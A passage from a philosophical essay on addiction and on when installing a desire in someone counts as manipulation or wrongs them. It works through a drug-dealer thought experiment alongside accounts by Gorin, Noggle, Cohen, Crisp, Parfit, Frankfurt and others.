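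Heyman also used national surveys, which include people who never seek treatment. He concluded that most addicts recover by their mid-thirties, often with minimal help, and that most of those who don't have other psychiatric illnesses. Holton and Berridge accept the general pattern. Burdman (2021), in *A Pluralistic Account of Degrees of Control in Addiction*, notes that the surveys can be interpreted in other ways. The surveys are evidence against the idea that addicts have no control at all, but someone who stops using drugs at 34 may have spent ten years trying to quit.

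Robinson and Berridge suggest instead that many people who stop on their own may never have become strongly sensitised. This could be true, but it would make the theory consistent with almost any recovery rate unless researchers can measure sensitisation separately from whether people quit. Brain responses to drug cues might provide such a measure, and some studies have found that stronger responses predict relapse.

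Pickard's objection concerns the animal experiments behind the idea of compulsion. In some early ones, rats with unlimited cocaine pressed a lever for it until they died, 90 percent of them within three weeks. Each rat was alone in a bare chamber, and cocaine suppresses hunger and thirst. The title of Pickard's recent book, *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage With Nothing but Cocaine* (2026), refers to these conditions. According to the Society of Addiction Psychology's *What would you do alone in a cage with nothing but cocaine?* (2026), rats in later experiments behaved differently when they had company or an alternative reward. This weakens any inference from the dying rats to Ana, who has a job, a sister and a bookkeeping course. The objection doesn't apply to Wyvell's experiment, because Wyvell never claimed that the rats couldn't stop.

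Pickard distinguishes cue-induced, goal-focused and attachment-based craving for drugs. Robinson and Berridge's theory mainly concerns the first. If someone craves a drug as a means to some goal, such as relief from misery, the desire is derived. Hogarth (2020) defends a view of this kind in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, arguing that people in distress come to value the drug too highly. Such a craving might go away if the distress did, or if the person found something that relieved it better.

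The pure choice view does not easily explain relapse. Holton and Berridge point out that people who have been through withdrawal have already endured the hardship of quitting and know better than anyone what addiction is like. If addicts were simply choosing with poor information or too little thought for the future, these people should be the least likely to start again. In fact, they are much more likely to take up the drug than people who never started. A choice theorist could answer that they still have whatever troubles first made the drug attractive. That may explain part of the difference, but relapse typically follows a cue, sometimes long after the person has stopped.

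### The middle position

Holton and Berridge explain addiction with two systems, one that produces desires and one that controls which of them a person acts on. Addiction is a fault in the first system. The second usually still works, but using it takes effort and it weakens with use. They place craving somewhere between a desire and an intention, because a craving leads fairly directly to action unless the person stops it, without first being weighed against other considerations. The previous section gave Ana's craving a value of 12 and added it to her other values. If Holton and Berridge are right, that calculation describes her only when she stops to deliberate, and often the craving would lead her to act before she deliberated.

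On this account, self-control depends partly on what people believe about it. An addict who thinks she will eventually give in has little reason to resist today. A dealer could exploit this by telling Ana that nobody gets off the drug. He would then be using a false belief to protect a desire, even though he hadn't needed any false belief to create it.

Burdman agrees that addicts keep some control, but he doubts that the strength of their desires sets them apart. He gives the example of a tennis player who has dreamed for years of winning her first big tournament and makes great sacrifices for it. Her desire is enormously strong, but nobody thinks she has lost control of her tennis. He attributes the difference to the stubbornness described in the previous section.

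He argues that this stubbornness puts an extra burden on self-control. People ordinarily manage their desires by resisting them or by losing them once experience or judgment turns against them. Losing a desire takes no willpower, but if that doesn't happen, an addict has to resist the desire every time it returns. Robinson and Berridge have come to a similar view of compulsion, writing that a motivational compulsion "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it", and that a person may resist it many times and still give in once.

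These accounts differ over what is wrong with the addict's desire, but the dealer could succeed under any of them. He needs Ana to have a desire that comes back often, that her experience of the drug does little to weaken, and that she sometimes fails to resist. The desire doesn't have to make her incapable of going to her course.

### How often it happens

Most people who take an addictive drug do not become addicted. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted to it, and that under 4 percent of people whose doctors prescribe opioids for pain develop problematic use. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because they measure different outcomes and people who try heroin differ in many ways from patients in pain. Still, a gap of at least sixfold between users of the same class of drug suggests that the drug alone does not determine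 who becomes addicted.

Even the higher figure overstates the effect of one dose. It includes everyone who tried heroin and eventually became addicted, and many of them chose to take it repeatedly before they did. If the dealer secretly drugs Ana once, she will not seek out a second dose of a drug she doesn't know she has had. A real injection would seldom have the effect of Parfit's imaginary one, which produces an extremely strong desire every morning from then on.

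So a real dealer has to give repeated doses, and their pattern matters. In experiments, rats that took cocaine in short binges with pauses between them became more sensitised, and behaved more like addicts, than rats with hours of continuous access. Irregular rewards may also help the dealer, since rats find a cue that predicts food half the time more attractive than one that predicts it every time. The several weeks of doses in the original example are therefore more realistic than a single spiked coffee, although the dealer would probably still fail with many of his targets.

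The dealer also needs a suitable setting, because cravings depend heavily on cues that the drug is available. Flight attendants who smoke typically have little craving during a long flight but begin to want a cigarette as landing approaches. If Ana has only taken the drug at the dealer's flat, she may sit through the bookkeeping class without much trouble but find the walk home far harder.

Finally, the dealer does better with people who already need something. Stress makes sensitisation more likely and strengthens existing cravings, and many people take drugs to relieve distress or to fit in. A dealer who wanted customers would look first for someone lonely or in pain. This makes the free sample harder to distinguish from the sale to someone already addicted. The lonely buyer did not crave the drug before she met the dealer, but she wanted relief or company, and she may have come back for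 the second and third doses because of that. By the time she craves the drug for its own sake, the dealer has exploited an existing desire and created a new one.

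## What separates installing a desire from rational persuasion

One simple answer is that persuasion changes beliefs and manipulation changes desires. The adviser told Ana something about a medicine, while the dealer made her want a drug. Joel Rudinow, who invented the example of the man at the fork in the road, came close to this answer in 1978. As Todd reports his view, deceiving people to give them new goals is manipulation, but sending drivers to Minsk isn't, because it takes advantage of a goal they already have.

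The answer fails because learning facts can change desires too. Ana began to want the medicine only when the adviser told her it worked. The answer also fails because many manipulators change people's beliefs. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a presidential candidate who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture in his speeches so that religious voters will think he is like them. They already wanted a president who shared their faith, so he gives them a false belief about himself but no new goal. He still seems to manipulate them.

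A better version would mention only intrinsic desires. On that version, persuasion can produce derived desires, as the adviser did, but a new intrinsic desire must come from something else, such as a drug. This is true only if reasoning cannot produce intrinsic desires, and philosophers have long disputed whether it can.

### Can reasoning produce an intrinsic desire?

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason cannot move anyone by itself. Ana can learn by reasoning that a medicine prevents migraines, but this affects what she does only because she already wants to be rid of them. Michael Smith gave a modern argument for this view in "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987). A belief is meant to fit the world, so if Ana believes that a course has a free place and then sees that it is full, she will normally give up the belief. But if she wants the course to have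 a free place, seeing that it is full will not remove the desire, and may lead her to ring the college and plead. Evidence therefore doesn't bear on an intrinsic desire as it bears on a belief. On the Humean view, reasoning can produce new motivation only from desires the person already has.

Thomas Nagel disagreed in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), arguing that people sometimes want something because they have first recognised a reason to pursue it. A man might read about how pigs live on factory farms, conclude that their suffering matters as much as his dog's, and come to care about it for its own sake. He would say he cares because he saw a reason to. A Humean can answer that he already wanted to prevent suffering in general, which makes the new concern derived, or that the reading merely aroused his sympathy. This answer is hard to refute, because a Humean can always credit the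 man with a suitable earlier desire. For the same reason, its fit with his case is not strong evidence for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes a wider version of the same divide. Instrumentalist theories explain practical reasoning by how beliefs and desires interact, while Kantian theories treat it as a test of whether a plan has sufficient and consistent reasons behind it. Some philosophers, such as Bernard Williams, take positions in between. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), Williams held that a person's reasons must connect with motives they already have, but he counted imagination as part of deliberation and thought it could create new desires.

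The simple answer fails whether Hume or Nagel was right. If Hume was right, reasoning creates no new intrinsic desires, so we still need a way to tell the dealer apart from a friend with opera tickets. If Nagel was right, persuasion can produce intrinsic desires after all.

Many Humeans think that a desire, once someone has it, gives them a reason to satisfy it. Warren Quinn argued against them in "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993) with the example of a man who feels an urge to turn on every radio he sees. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and he sees nothing good about radios being on. Quinn thought the urge gives him no reason at all to turn on a radio.

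Whether the craving gives Ana a reason to buy the medicine makes a large difference to her. In the earlier calculation, the dealer hooked her on a migraine medicine that would probably not help her. With the craving, the medicine was worth 10.5 to her and the course 10. If the craving does give her a reason, she is right to buy the medicine, but only just. If it is like the urge to turn on radios, the medicine is really worth −1.5, and she gives up a course worth 10 to get it.

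### Acquiring a taste

People acquire many of their intrinsic desires by trying things. Suppose Ana tastes a cheese at a market stall, likes it and wants more. The stallholder hoped for this and gave her no argument, but few people would say that he manipulated her. She learned what the cheese was like by tasting it. If she had disliked it, she would not have wanted more, and if it disappoints her later, she will probably want it less. Ana also learns how pleasant the drug is from the dealer's free sample, but if further doses sensitise her, her desire will no longer depend on what she learned by trying it.

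L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices where a person can find out what something is like only by going through it. Someone who has never eaten a durian cannot learn its taste from a description. Having a child is a more serious example, because it also changes what many parents care about most. Paul argues that people cannot make such a choice in the usual way, by working out how good each outcome would be for them, because they don't know what the outcome would be like and would judge it afterwards with different preferences. She suggests they ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

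Her argument applies to the open offer. The dealer can tell Ana how likely a craving is, but not what it is like to have one, so Ana's agreement is less informed than it appears. But this can't be enough to make him a manipulator, since a friend who encourages Ana to have a child, and is honest about the sleepless nights, leaves her ignorant in the same way.

Parenthood also shows that someone can help to install a desire without doing anything objectionable. Parents love a newborn without needing evidence of its merits, probably in part because of hormones. A midwife who lays the baby on its mother's chest to encourage that love is helping to create an intrinsic desire by a process that gives the mother no reason to have it. Most mothers hoped to feel this love and are glad of it afterwards, which may be why nobody objects to what the midwife does.

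Agnes Callard examines slower changes in *Aspiration* (2018). One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. She can't yet listen for a music lover's reasons, so she promises herself chocolate if she stays awake through the symphony. Callard says such a person acts on "proleptic" reasons, which combine a motive she already has with a value she grasps only dimly and hopes to understand better. If Callard is right, reason can guide someone towards a new intrinsic desire even though no argument from their present desires leads to it.

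A teacher who helps this student may use deadlines, praise and bribes. These aren't evidence about music, but they support an effort the student has chosen to make, and she can judge along the way whether the symphonies are starting to make sense. Ana, by contrast, doesn't aspire to crave the drug. Even when she accepts the open offer, she wants to relax and treats the craving as a risk.

### What counts as manipulation

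These examples suggest that whether someone manipulates depends on more than whether they create a desire. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation, and we can test each by asking whether, under that definition, the four dealers manipulate Ana into giving up her course.

According to Gorin, the dominant view is that manipulators either bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities. These are the capacities to revise beliefs logically, weigh options, adjust one's values to new information and act on one's judgement. Subverting them means making them work badly. Gorin borrows an example of subversion from Eric Cave's work on what Cave calls motive manipulation. A man has grudgingly agreed to go to the opening of a play. On the way, he sets off his companion's compulsion to check the stove, and they turn back and miss the opening. Like Ana, the companion abandons a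 settled plan because someone else has aroused a desire in her, though she already had the compulsion.

But influence that bypasses reason is very common. Todd mentions wearing cologne on a date, which may attract the other person without giving them anything to think about. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, adds a friendly pat on the shoulder for a colleague having a hard time. Neither seems manipulative. Todd suggests cologne is acceptable partly because people on dates know that others will try to look and smell attractive.

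Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they describe this as influencing people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and could not easily become aware of. The encyclopedia objects that people can hardly fail to notice nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips. Radim Belohrad has proposed that manipulators need only hide their intentions, but a teenager who nags for a new phone does not hide theirs.

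Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short of those ideals. Beliefs should be true and relevant, for instance, and desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do. The influencer's own view of how the target ought to believe, desire and feel sets the standard. In 2025 Noggle expanded this into the Mistake Account, on which manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake, either by having a faulty mental state or by making an akratic choice, which goes against their own judgement. He includes akratic choices to explain tactics such as nagging, since a parent whose teenager nags for a phone may buy it while still thinking it a bad idea.

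Gorin holds that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. In the definition Cohen quotes, someone manipulates another person into an action if they influence them deliberately, without coercion, and meet at least one of four further conditions. The influencer may think the person lacks sufficient reason for the action. They may think the person has sufficient reason but not be motivated by that reason. They may be motivated by it but get the person to act for some other reason. Or they may use a means of influence that doesn't reliably track reasons, such as background music.

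Massimo Renzo's 2025 definition is closer to the idea of subversion. In his view, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers mean many different things by "reasons", including what is actually best for someone and what seems best to them. Definitions like Renzo's and Gorin's are hard to assess until we know which meaning each philosopher intends.

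Cohen thinks no definition of manipulation will succeed, so he treats it as a cluster concept. He lists features that make influence more manipulative, though none is required: the influencer intends to operate the person like a mechanism, gets into their head, exploits their psychological vulnerabilities, isn't transparent, affects them in ways they don't want, or departs from what people expect in the situation. Most of these features come in degrees.

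| View of manipulation | Secret dose | Free sample | Open offer | Sale to someone already addicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing the person's assessment of what to want | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| Faulty mental states (Noggle 1996) | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the dealer thinks that Ana ought to want the drug | No, unless he stirs up the craving |
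| Mistake Account (Noggle 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the craving is a mistake or Ana acts against her judgement | Only if she buys against her judgement |
| Failure to track reasons (Gorin) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, along with much ordinary selling |
| Interference with responding to reasons (Renzo) | Yes | Yes | Only if the craving gives her no reason | Probably not |
| Cluster concept (Cohen) | Clear case | Fairly clear case | Borderline case | Weaker case |

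### The two dealers who deceive

The secret dose counts as manipulation on every view in the table, but Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, would probably disagree. She uses a modified version of Noggle's 1996 definition. In one of her examples, Mike wants his daughter Janice to cancel a trip to Brazil, so he secretly gives her ecstasy. The drug makes her more agreeable, and she cancels. Barnhill grants that Janice's emotions, motives and deliberation all fall short of the ideal, but she doesn't think Mike has manipulated her. She holds that manipulation has to influence beliefs, desires or emotions directly, and that drugging someone doesn't.

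Barnhill admits that it is hard to say what "directly" means here. She wants it to include baking cookies before a house viewing so that the smell will appeal to buyers, but a smell doesn't obviously affect people more directly than a drug does. Her remark about lying and intimidation may explain the drug-dealer case better. She suggests that both are common enough to have their own names, so people don't call them manipulation even if they fit the underlying idea. The same could be true of drugging. Saying that the dealer manipulated Ana would then sound odd only because "he drugged her" is more informative.

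In the free-sample case, the influence is only partly hidden, since Ana knows that she is taking a drug. She could easily have discovered the risk if a quick search would have revealed it, but not if the drug is so new that only the dealer knows. It seems strange for the verdict to depend on how well known the risk is, because the dealer does the same thing to her either way.

The dealer also deceives Ana, but deception alone may not amount to manipulation. Cohen describes Smith, who wakes up in a bad mood and wants to avoid conversation. When a passer-by asks whether the street leads to the market, Smith lies and says he has no idea. He does nothing else to influence the man's mind. The dealer goes further because, by staying silent, he gets Ana to take something that will keep influencing her from within.

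### The open offer

Ana knows the drug, the risk and what the dealer wants, so on the hidden-influence view he doesn't manipulate her. Defenders of the view might reply that a cue can draw a sensitised person towards a drug without their noticing, so part of the influence is hidden on the evening itself. But their definition also requires that the person couldn't easily become aware of the influence, and the dealer has told Ana what to look out for. They could instead accept that he doesn't manipulate her and say that he wrongs her in some other way. That is consistent, but it implies that a dealer could avoid manipulating people just by telling them about the drug, the risk and what he wants.

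A case in Gorin's working draft, *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, counts against that position. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other tries to make her relapse by drinking in front of her, offering her drinks and describing the pleasures of being drunk. He doesn't hide what he is doing. She relapses during a stressful period, her work suffers, and he gets the promotion. Gorin concludes that people can manipulate without deceiving, and it is hard to disagree. However, the rival arouses a desire his colleague already has, and she never agreed to any of it, whereas Ana accepted the first dose. Someone could think that the rival manipulates his colleague and still deny that the open dealer manipulates Ana.

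On Noggle's 1996 definition, whether the dealer manipulates Ana depends on what he believes. He manipulates her if he thinks the craving will leave her wanting something she has no good reason to want, and he is trying to bring that about. But some dealers use the drug themselves and sincerely believe that everyone would be better off wanting it. Such a dealer isn't trying to give Ana a desire he considers faulty, so on this definition he isn't manipulating her. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account influencer-centred. It treats the two dealers differently even though Ana could end up with the same craving, and lose the same course, after meeting either of them. On Gorin's definition both manipulate her, because a dose of a drug doesn't track reasons, whatever the dealer believes.

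Renzo's definition raises the question about radios again. If a craving gives Ana a reason, the dealer has changed her reasons without interfering with her ability to respond to them. She weighs the drug against the course and gets the right answer. If the craving gives her no reason, he has made her respond to something that only feels like one. In the cases of the secret dose and the free sample, he interferes with her reasoning whether or not cravings give reasons, because he also keeps from her a fact that she would have taken into account.

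### The sale to someone already addicted

The fourth dealer creates no desire and tells no lies. On the bypassing view he does nothing manipulative, since he makes Ana an offer and she considers it. On the Mistake Account, whether he manipulates her depends on how she considers it. If she buys while thinking that she shouldn't, and he relies on this, he manipulates her. If her craving has led her to believe that the drug is worth the money, he may not be manipulating her, unless her new opinion counts as a mistake that he induced. The dealer might say the same words in both cases without knowing which is true of her.

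Gorin's definition covers this dealer, because he wants the 200 euros and doesn't care whether Ana has good reason to buy. But the cheese seller could also meet one of Gorin's four conditions, if he believes that his customers have good reason to buy cheese but sells it only for the money. Cohen similarly argues that if people always acted out of self-interest, as some thinkers have believed, nearly all good advice would count as manipulation. One could answer that a decent seller is guided by his customers' reasons to some extent, because he would stop selling a cheese that made people ill. This answer helps, but it makes manipulation depend on what sellers would do in circumstances that may never arise.

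Rudinow's final definition fits the sale better. He held that people manipulate either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, and the dealer plays on Ana's addiction. Barnhill offers a related definition, in which a manipulator may also create a situation that turns a harmless trait into a weakness and then get the person to give in to it. The open offer nearly fits this definition, since the dealer first makes Ana vulnerable and then profits from it, but he changes Ana herself and not just her situation.

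Timing can make the sale more manipulative without creating a new desire. Cohen describes a beggar who follows a family into a shop that sells expensive chocolates. The beggar approaches the father when the father's wallet is out and his children are watching, and the father gives him money. Cohen thinks the beggar manipulates the father, even though the father acts on values he really holds and makes no mistake. A dealer who waits outside Ana's office on payday uses the same skill, though her giving in is less likely to reflect her values.

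Cohen's list of features explains why the four dealers seem to form a scale. The secret dose has all of them to a high degree. The free sample has most of them, though Ana knows that she is taking something. The open dealer is transparent, but he still uses her brain's response to the drug and leaves her with a craving she doesn't want. The fourth dealer only exploits an existing vulnerability. The ranking is plausible, but Cohen's view sets no point on the scale where manipulation begins, which may not satisfy someone who wants to know whether the open dealer is a manipulator.

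### Manipulating people with good reasons

So far, the adviser has been the example of non-manipulative influence, but Gorin argues that people can manipulate others even with sound reasoning. In one of his cases, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time. He spends those months winning your trust by giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, and by criticising other people who lie. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Everything you came to believe was true, and you had good reason to trust him. Yet Gorin thinks that if you found the man's diary a year later, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along.

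In another case, a politician called Green cares only about global warming, and most voters oppose what she wants to do about it. She uses polls to find the most popular policies on every other issue, argues for them persuasively and wins. Gorin lets us suppose that these policies are right, so the voters had good reason to support her. He says she still manipulated them, because she was interested only in whether her arguments would work. Claudia Mills had written that manipulators treat reasons as levers and pass off bad ones as good. Gorin agrees that manipulators treat reasons as levers, but points out that those reasons can be good ones.

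Suppose the clinic pays the adviser 50 euros for every new patient. The facts about the medicine are still true, Ana still checks them, and she would still go back to the course if a specialist corrected them. But the adviser is thinking only of her fee. On Gorin's definition, the adviser manipulates Ana, even though she has not bypassed Ana's reasoning and the only desire she has created is derived and rests on good evidence.

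Many people will find this too strict, and a pair of Cohen's cases suggests why. David likes a friend of Dina's and hopes Dina will bring her to a party. In the first version, Dina asks him whether she should go, and he truthfully tells her that she would meet useful contacts there. Cohen doesn't count this as manipulation. In the second version, David raises the subject himself, knowing that Dina is attracted to him and will probably read more into the invitation. Cohen counts this as manipulation, though David gives her the same good reason. Gorin's definition doesn't mention who starts the conversation. By Cohen's standard, however, an adviser with a commission does nothing manipulative if Ana comes to her and asks about migraine treatments, but might if she goes looking for people with migraines.

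It is also possible that Gorin's examples are manipulative because they involve a hidden motive. The would-be liar seems to be giving advice out of goodwill, and the voters don't know what Green plans to do in office. If the liar announced his plan on the first day, or Green told voters that she had chosen her policies from a poll, they would seem much less manipulative. The open dealer, by contrast, has a plain motive but gives Ana no reason to want what he makes her want. A definition based on hidden motives would therefore cover Green but not the dealer, while one based on bypassing reason would cover the dealer but not Green. The difficulty of covering both cases with one idea supports Cohen's doubts about definitions, though Gorin covers both by listing four separate conditions.

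### How far the two categories overlap

Installing a desire is different from manipulating someone, though the two often occur together. Green manipulates her voters without giving them any new intrinsic desire. Conversely, Barnhill quotes Noggle's example of a psychologist who uses conditioning to give a patient desires that match what the patient already believes there is reason to do. If Ana asked a psychologist to condition her to enjoy studying, she would acquire an intrinsic desire by a process that gave her no reason to have it. Noggle would call this therapy. Cohen replies that therapy can also be manipulation, and cites Freud's account of patients who fall in love with their analyst because the analyst has taken on the role of a parent. A good result does not guarantee that the method was acceptable. But Cohen's objection depends on the analyst seducing the patient covertly, whereas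 Ana's psychologist would openly do what she asked.

Almost everyone will agree that installing a desire without the person's wish or knowledge is manipulative, unless they share Barnhill's reluctance to use the word for drugging. The disagreement is mainly about people like the open dealer, who get consent to the cause of a desire but not to everything the desire later leads to. On Gorin's definition, the dealer is a manipulator because a dose doesn't track reasons, which has little to do with desires in particular. If he had given Ana a drug that caused a phobia of classrooms, she would still have missed the course, and Gorin would have to call that manipulation too. Philosophers also disagree about whether a manipulator must intend to influence anyone. But we don't need to settle what manipulation is to establish that a process gave Ana a desire and gave her no reason to have it.

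## When creating a desire in someone wrongs them

The dealer gave Ana a desire without giving her a reason to have it. The midwife who helped a mother love her newborn did the same for the mother, and nobody thinks that she wronged her, so something else must explain why the dealer's conduct is wrong. Philosophers and economists have argued about this longest in connection with advertising.

### Galbraith and Hayek on manufactured wants

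John Kenneth Galbraith's complaint about advertising was mainly economic. Economists justified producing more goods by pointing to the wants those goods would satisfy, but producers also create many of those wants, which Galbraith called the dependence effect. He objected to creating a want and then citing its satisfaction as the reason for production. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his 1958 book *The Affluent Society*, he asks how much people can really want a new breakfast cereal if someone has to spend so much to make them want it. He thought a want had to be "original with" the person who had it to be urgent. He didn't object to silly tastes, and a passage quoted in Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith* defends satisfying even wants with "bizarre, frivolous, or even immoral origins".

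Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He agreed that people learn most of their wants from others. Probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate, and people come to want other things by seeing others enjoy them. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any. Hayek did not think his taste for Jane Austen was unimportant just because he had learned it from others. Schools try to give children a taste for literature, and even employ writers to help. If a want were worthless because the people who satisfy it also created it, literature would be worthless too.

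Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought that no producer could, because each competes with many others and with the example of the consumer's neighbours. A drug dealer has more power over what people want than a cereal company does. He fails with many of his targets, but where he succeeds, seeing her colleagues enjoy something else doesn't make Ana's craving fade. Hayek's defence of advertising therefore does little to justify the dealer's conduct.

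### Arrington and Crisp on autonomy

Later critics said that advertising violates people's autonomy, roughly their ability to act on their own desires and decisions. Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and Behavior Control*, denies that it often does. He imagines seeing a commercial for Grecian Formula 16, a dye for grey hair, suddenly wanting to be young again and rushing out to buy a bottle. The commercial caused this desire, but Arrington thinks it can still be his own if he accepts having it. A kleptomaniac who seeks treatment does not accept the desire to steal. Arrington likewise disowns the desire for A-1 Steak Sauce that a constantly repeated commercial gave him. He says he accepts most of the desires he gets from advertising, citing as evidence that he often buys the same products again without regret.

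Arrington also thinks that advertisers seldom control anyone. On his definition, A controls B only if A intends B to do something, this intention brings it about, and A intends to ensure that all the necessary conditions are in place. The dye company relies on a wish for youth that its customers already have. In a footnote, Arrington accepts that advertisers would control people to the extent that they deliberately moulded people's basic desires. The dealer does something close to this. Ana also disowns her craving, so the dealer fails both of the tests that Arrington used to clear advertisers.

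Roger Crisp thought these tests were too easy to pass. In *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire* (1987), he compares two shoppers. One reads about a sale and buys a jacket because he likes its colour and style. The other buys ice cream at a cinema in New Jersey that has been flashing messages on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. Arrington and Crisp both mention reports that ice cream sales rose dramatically. Eric Cave notes in *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* that the market researcher James Vicary's 1957 study of such messages was a hoax, so it is safer to treat the ice cream case as a thought experiment.

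Crisp argues that many people have a strong desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. If the filmgoers learned about the messages, they might still crave ice cream but would no longer accept the craving. Very effective manipulation would also make people keep buying the same product, so repeat purchases don't support Arrington's view. Crisp allows for manipulation that people have good reason to accept, such as an actor's use of body language that the audience doesn't consciously notice.

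Some people say they don't mind being manipulated. Crisp suggests that this may be a sign that they have been profoundly manipulated. He could be right about some of them, but if he says it about everyone who disagrees, nothing a consumer said could count against his view.

Crisp's comparison between education and brainwashing is more useful. A student can learn that she holds a belief because of how she was taught and still hold it, but Crisp thinks a victim of brainwashing could not. Similarly, Hayek could fully understand how he came to love Jane Austen and be untroubled by it. The outside origin of a desire therefore can't be what makes creating it wrong, since nearly all desires would then be suspect. Ana differs slightly from Crisp's brainwashed believer because she can fully understand how she came to crave the drug and go on craving it, but she can't then approve of the craving.

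### Harm, and a drug with a lifelong free supply

The simplest explanation is that the dealer harms Ana. She loses her savings and her course, and she may spend years trying to quit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that such harm makes manipulation worse, but that few if any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only because of harm. People can object to being manipulated even when it is meant to benefit them and does. Crisp expects readers to refuse to let him make all their decisions, even if they had conclusive proof that they would then have far more of everything they value apart from autonomy.

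Derek Parfit's addictive drug case involves almost no harm. In Parfit's full description, the man promises you ample supplies, and the morning desire becomes painful only if you don't satisfy it within an hour. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now. The only drawbacks are that you would dislike being addicted and would have to remember to carry the drug with you.

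Parfit was arguing against what he calls the summative theory, which adds up a positive number for each satisfied desire and a negative one for each frustrated desire, depending on its strength. Suppose satisfying the morning desire counts for 10 each day, and the frustrated wish not to be addicted counts for −2. These numbers are invented, but any numbers that make the craving much stronger than the regret will do. Your total rises by 8 a day, or 2,920 a year, so on this theory the man with the syringe has greatly improved your life. The case is an extreme version of Galbraith's dependence effect, since one man creates the desire and then takes credit for satisfying it.

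Parfit explains why we can't fix the theory by ignoring any desire that a person would rather not have. People in great pain strongly want it to stop, and they would rather not have that desire, because without it they would not be in pain. Ignoring that desire would imply that great pain cannot be bad for anyone. He prefers theories that count only global preferences, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Your global preferences would be not to become addicted and, afterwards, to stop being addicted. Your separate desires for the drug each morning don't count, because you have already considered them in forming those preferences.

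Chris Heathwood doubts that the drug is bad for you. In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, he finds it hard to imagine someone getting no pleasure from an injection that they strongly want, know they are getting, and still want as they get it. The psychological evidence described earlier makes this somewhat easier to imagine, because amphetamine made rats work harder for sugar without making them enjoy it more. But those rats did enjoy the sugar, so the evidence isn't decisive. Heathwood also asks how the injection differs from a friend introducing you to a harmless food that you come to crave and can always get. He thinks that if you wished to be rid of such a craving, you might be like someone whose strict religious upbringing has left them averse to innocent pleasures.

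Heathwood may be right about welfare, but the man with the syringe still seems to have wronged you. The friend let you decide whether to taste the food, while the man injected you without waiting for an answer. If the injection does you no harm, harm can't be the reason it was wrong.

### Desires a person would rather not have

Arrington took his test from Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, for things like drugs or courses, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to take it, and he wants to act on the desire not to take it. When he gives in to the craving, he acts on a desire that he doesn't want to act on.

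A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what it was like to crave the drug. The doctor wants to feel the craving but does not want it to make him take the drug. If a dealer secretly dosed him and he then acted on the craving, the dealer would have wronged him, even though he wanted to have the craving. Frankfurt thinks it matters most which desires people want to be moved by when they act.

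This gives a good account of what Ana suffers. The dealer has made her act on a desire that she doesn't want to act on. But people can create such conflicts without wronging anyone. A friend might describe Rome so well that a man who is saving for a house wants to go and wishes he didn't. The friend has done nothing wrong, even if the man gives in and books a flight.

The account also misses cases where there is no conflict. Suppose Ana has long wished she enjoyed studying, and a colleague secretly gives her a drug that makes her enjoy it. She now has a desire she wanted to have and to act on, but most people would still say the colleague should have asked her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, and Irving manipulates her so that she doesn't go back. He is helping her do what she decided to do, and he may be justified.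 But it would have been better to find another way, so his tactic still seems pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is a moral reason against it, which other reasons can outweigh.

### How the desire came about

Other philosophers think that a desire's history matters as well as whether the person accepts it. John Christman argued in "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) that a desire is a person's own if they did not resist its development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had. The person must also be minimally rational and able to reflect without interference. Ana would have resisted the secret dose if she had known about it. In the open offer, she knew what the drug might do and took it anyway, so on Christman's test the craving may be her own, although she hates it.

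The test can fail in another way. Consider a pianist whose father bullied her into practising as a child. She resisted then and still condemns what he did, but at forty she loves the piano and would be astonished to hear that this love isn't really hers. Her father may have wronged her by bullying her, but that doesn't make the love any less her own. One could reply that she has since made it her own through years of choosing to play. That seems right, but it means that a desire's bad beginning doesn't settle whether it is the person's own.

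Alfred Mele's best-known example, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), involves two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because, after much reflection, she has come to value philosophy above everything else. Beth is just as talented but lives a more relaxed life. Their dean wants Beth to work more, so he has brainwashers secretly give her values like Ann's. When Beth examines her new values, she approves of them completely. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous in having these values and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life and left her with values she cannot shed.

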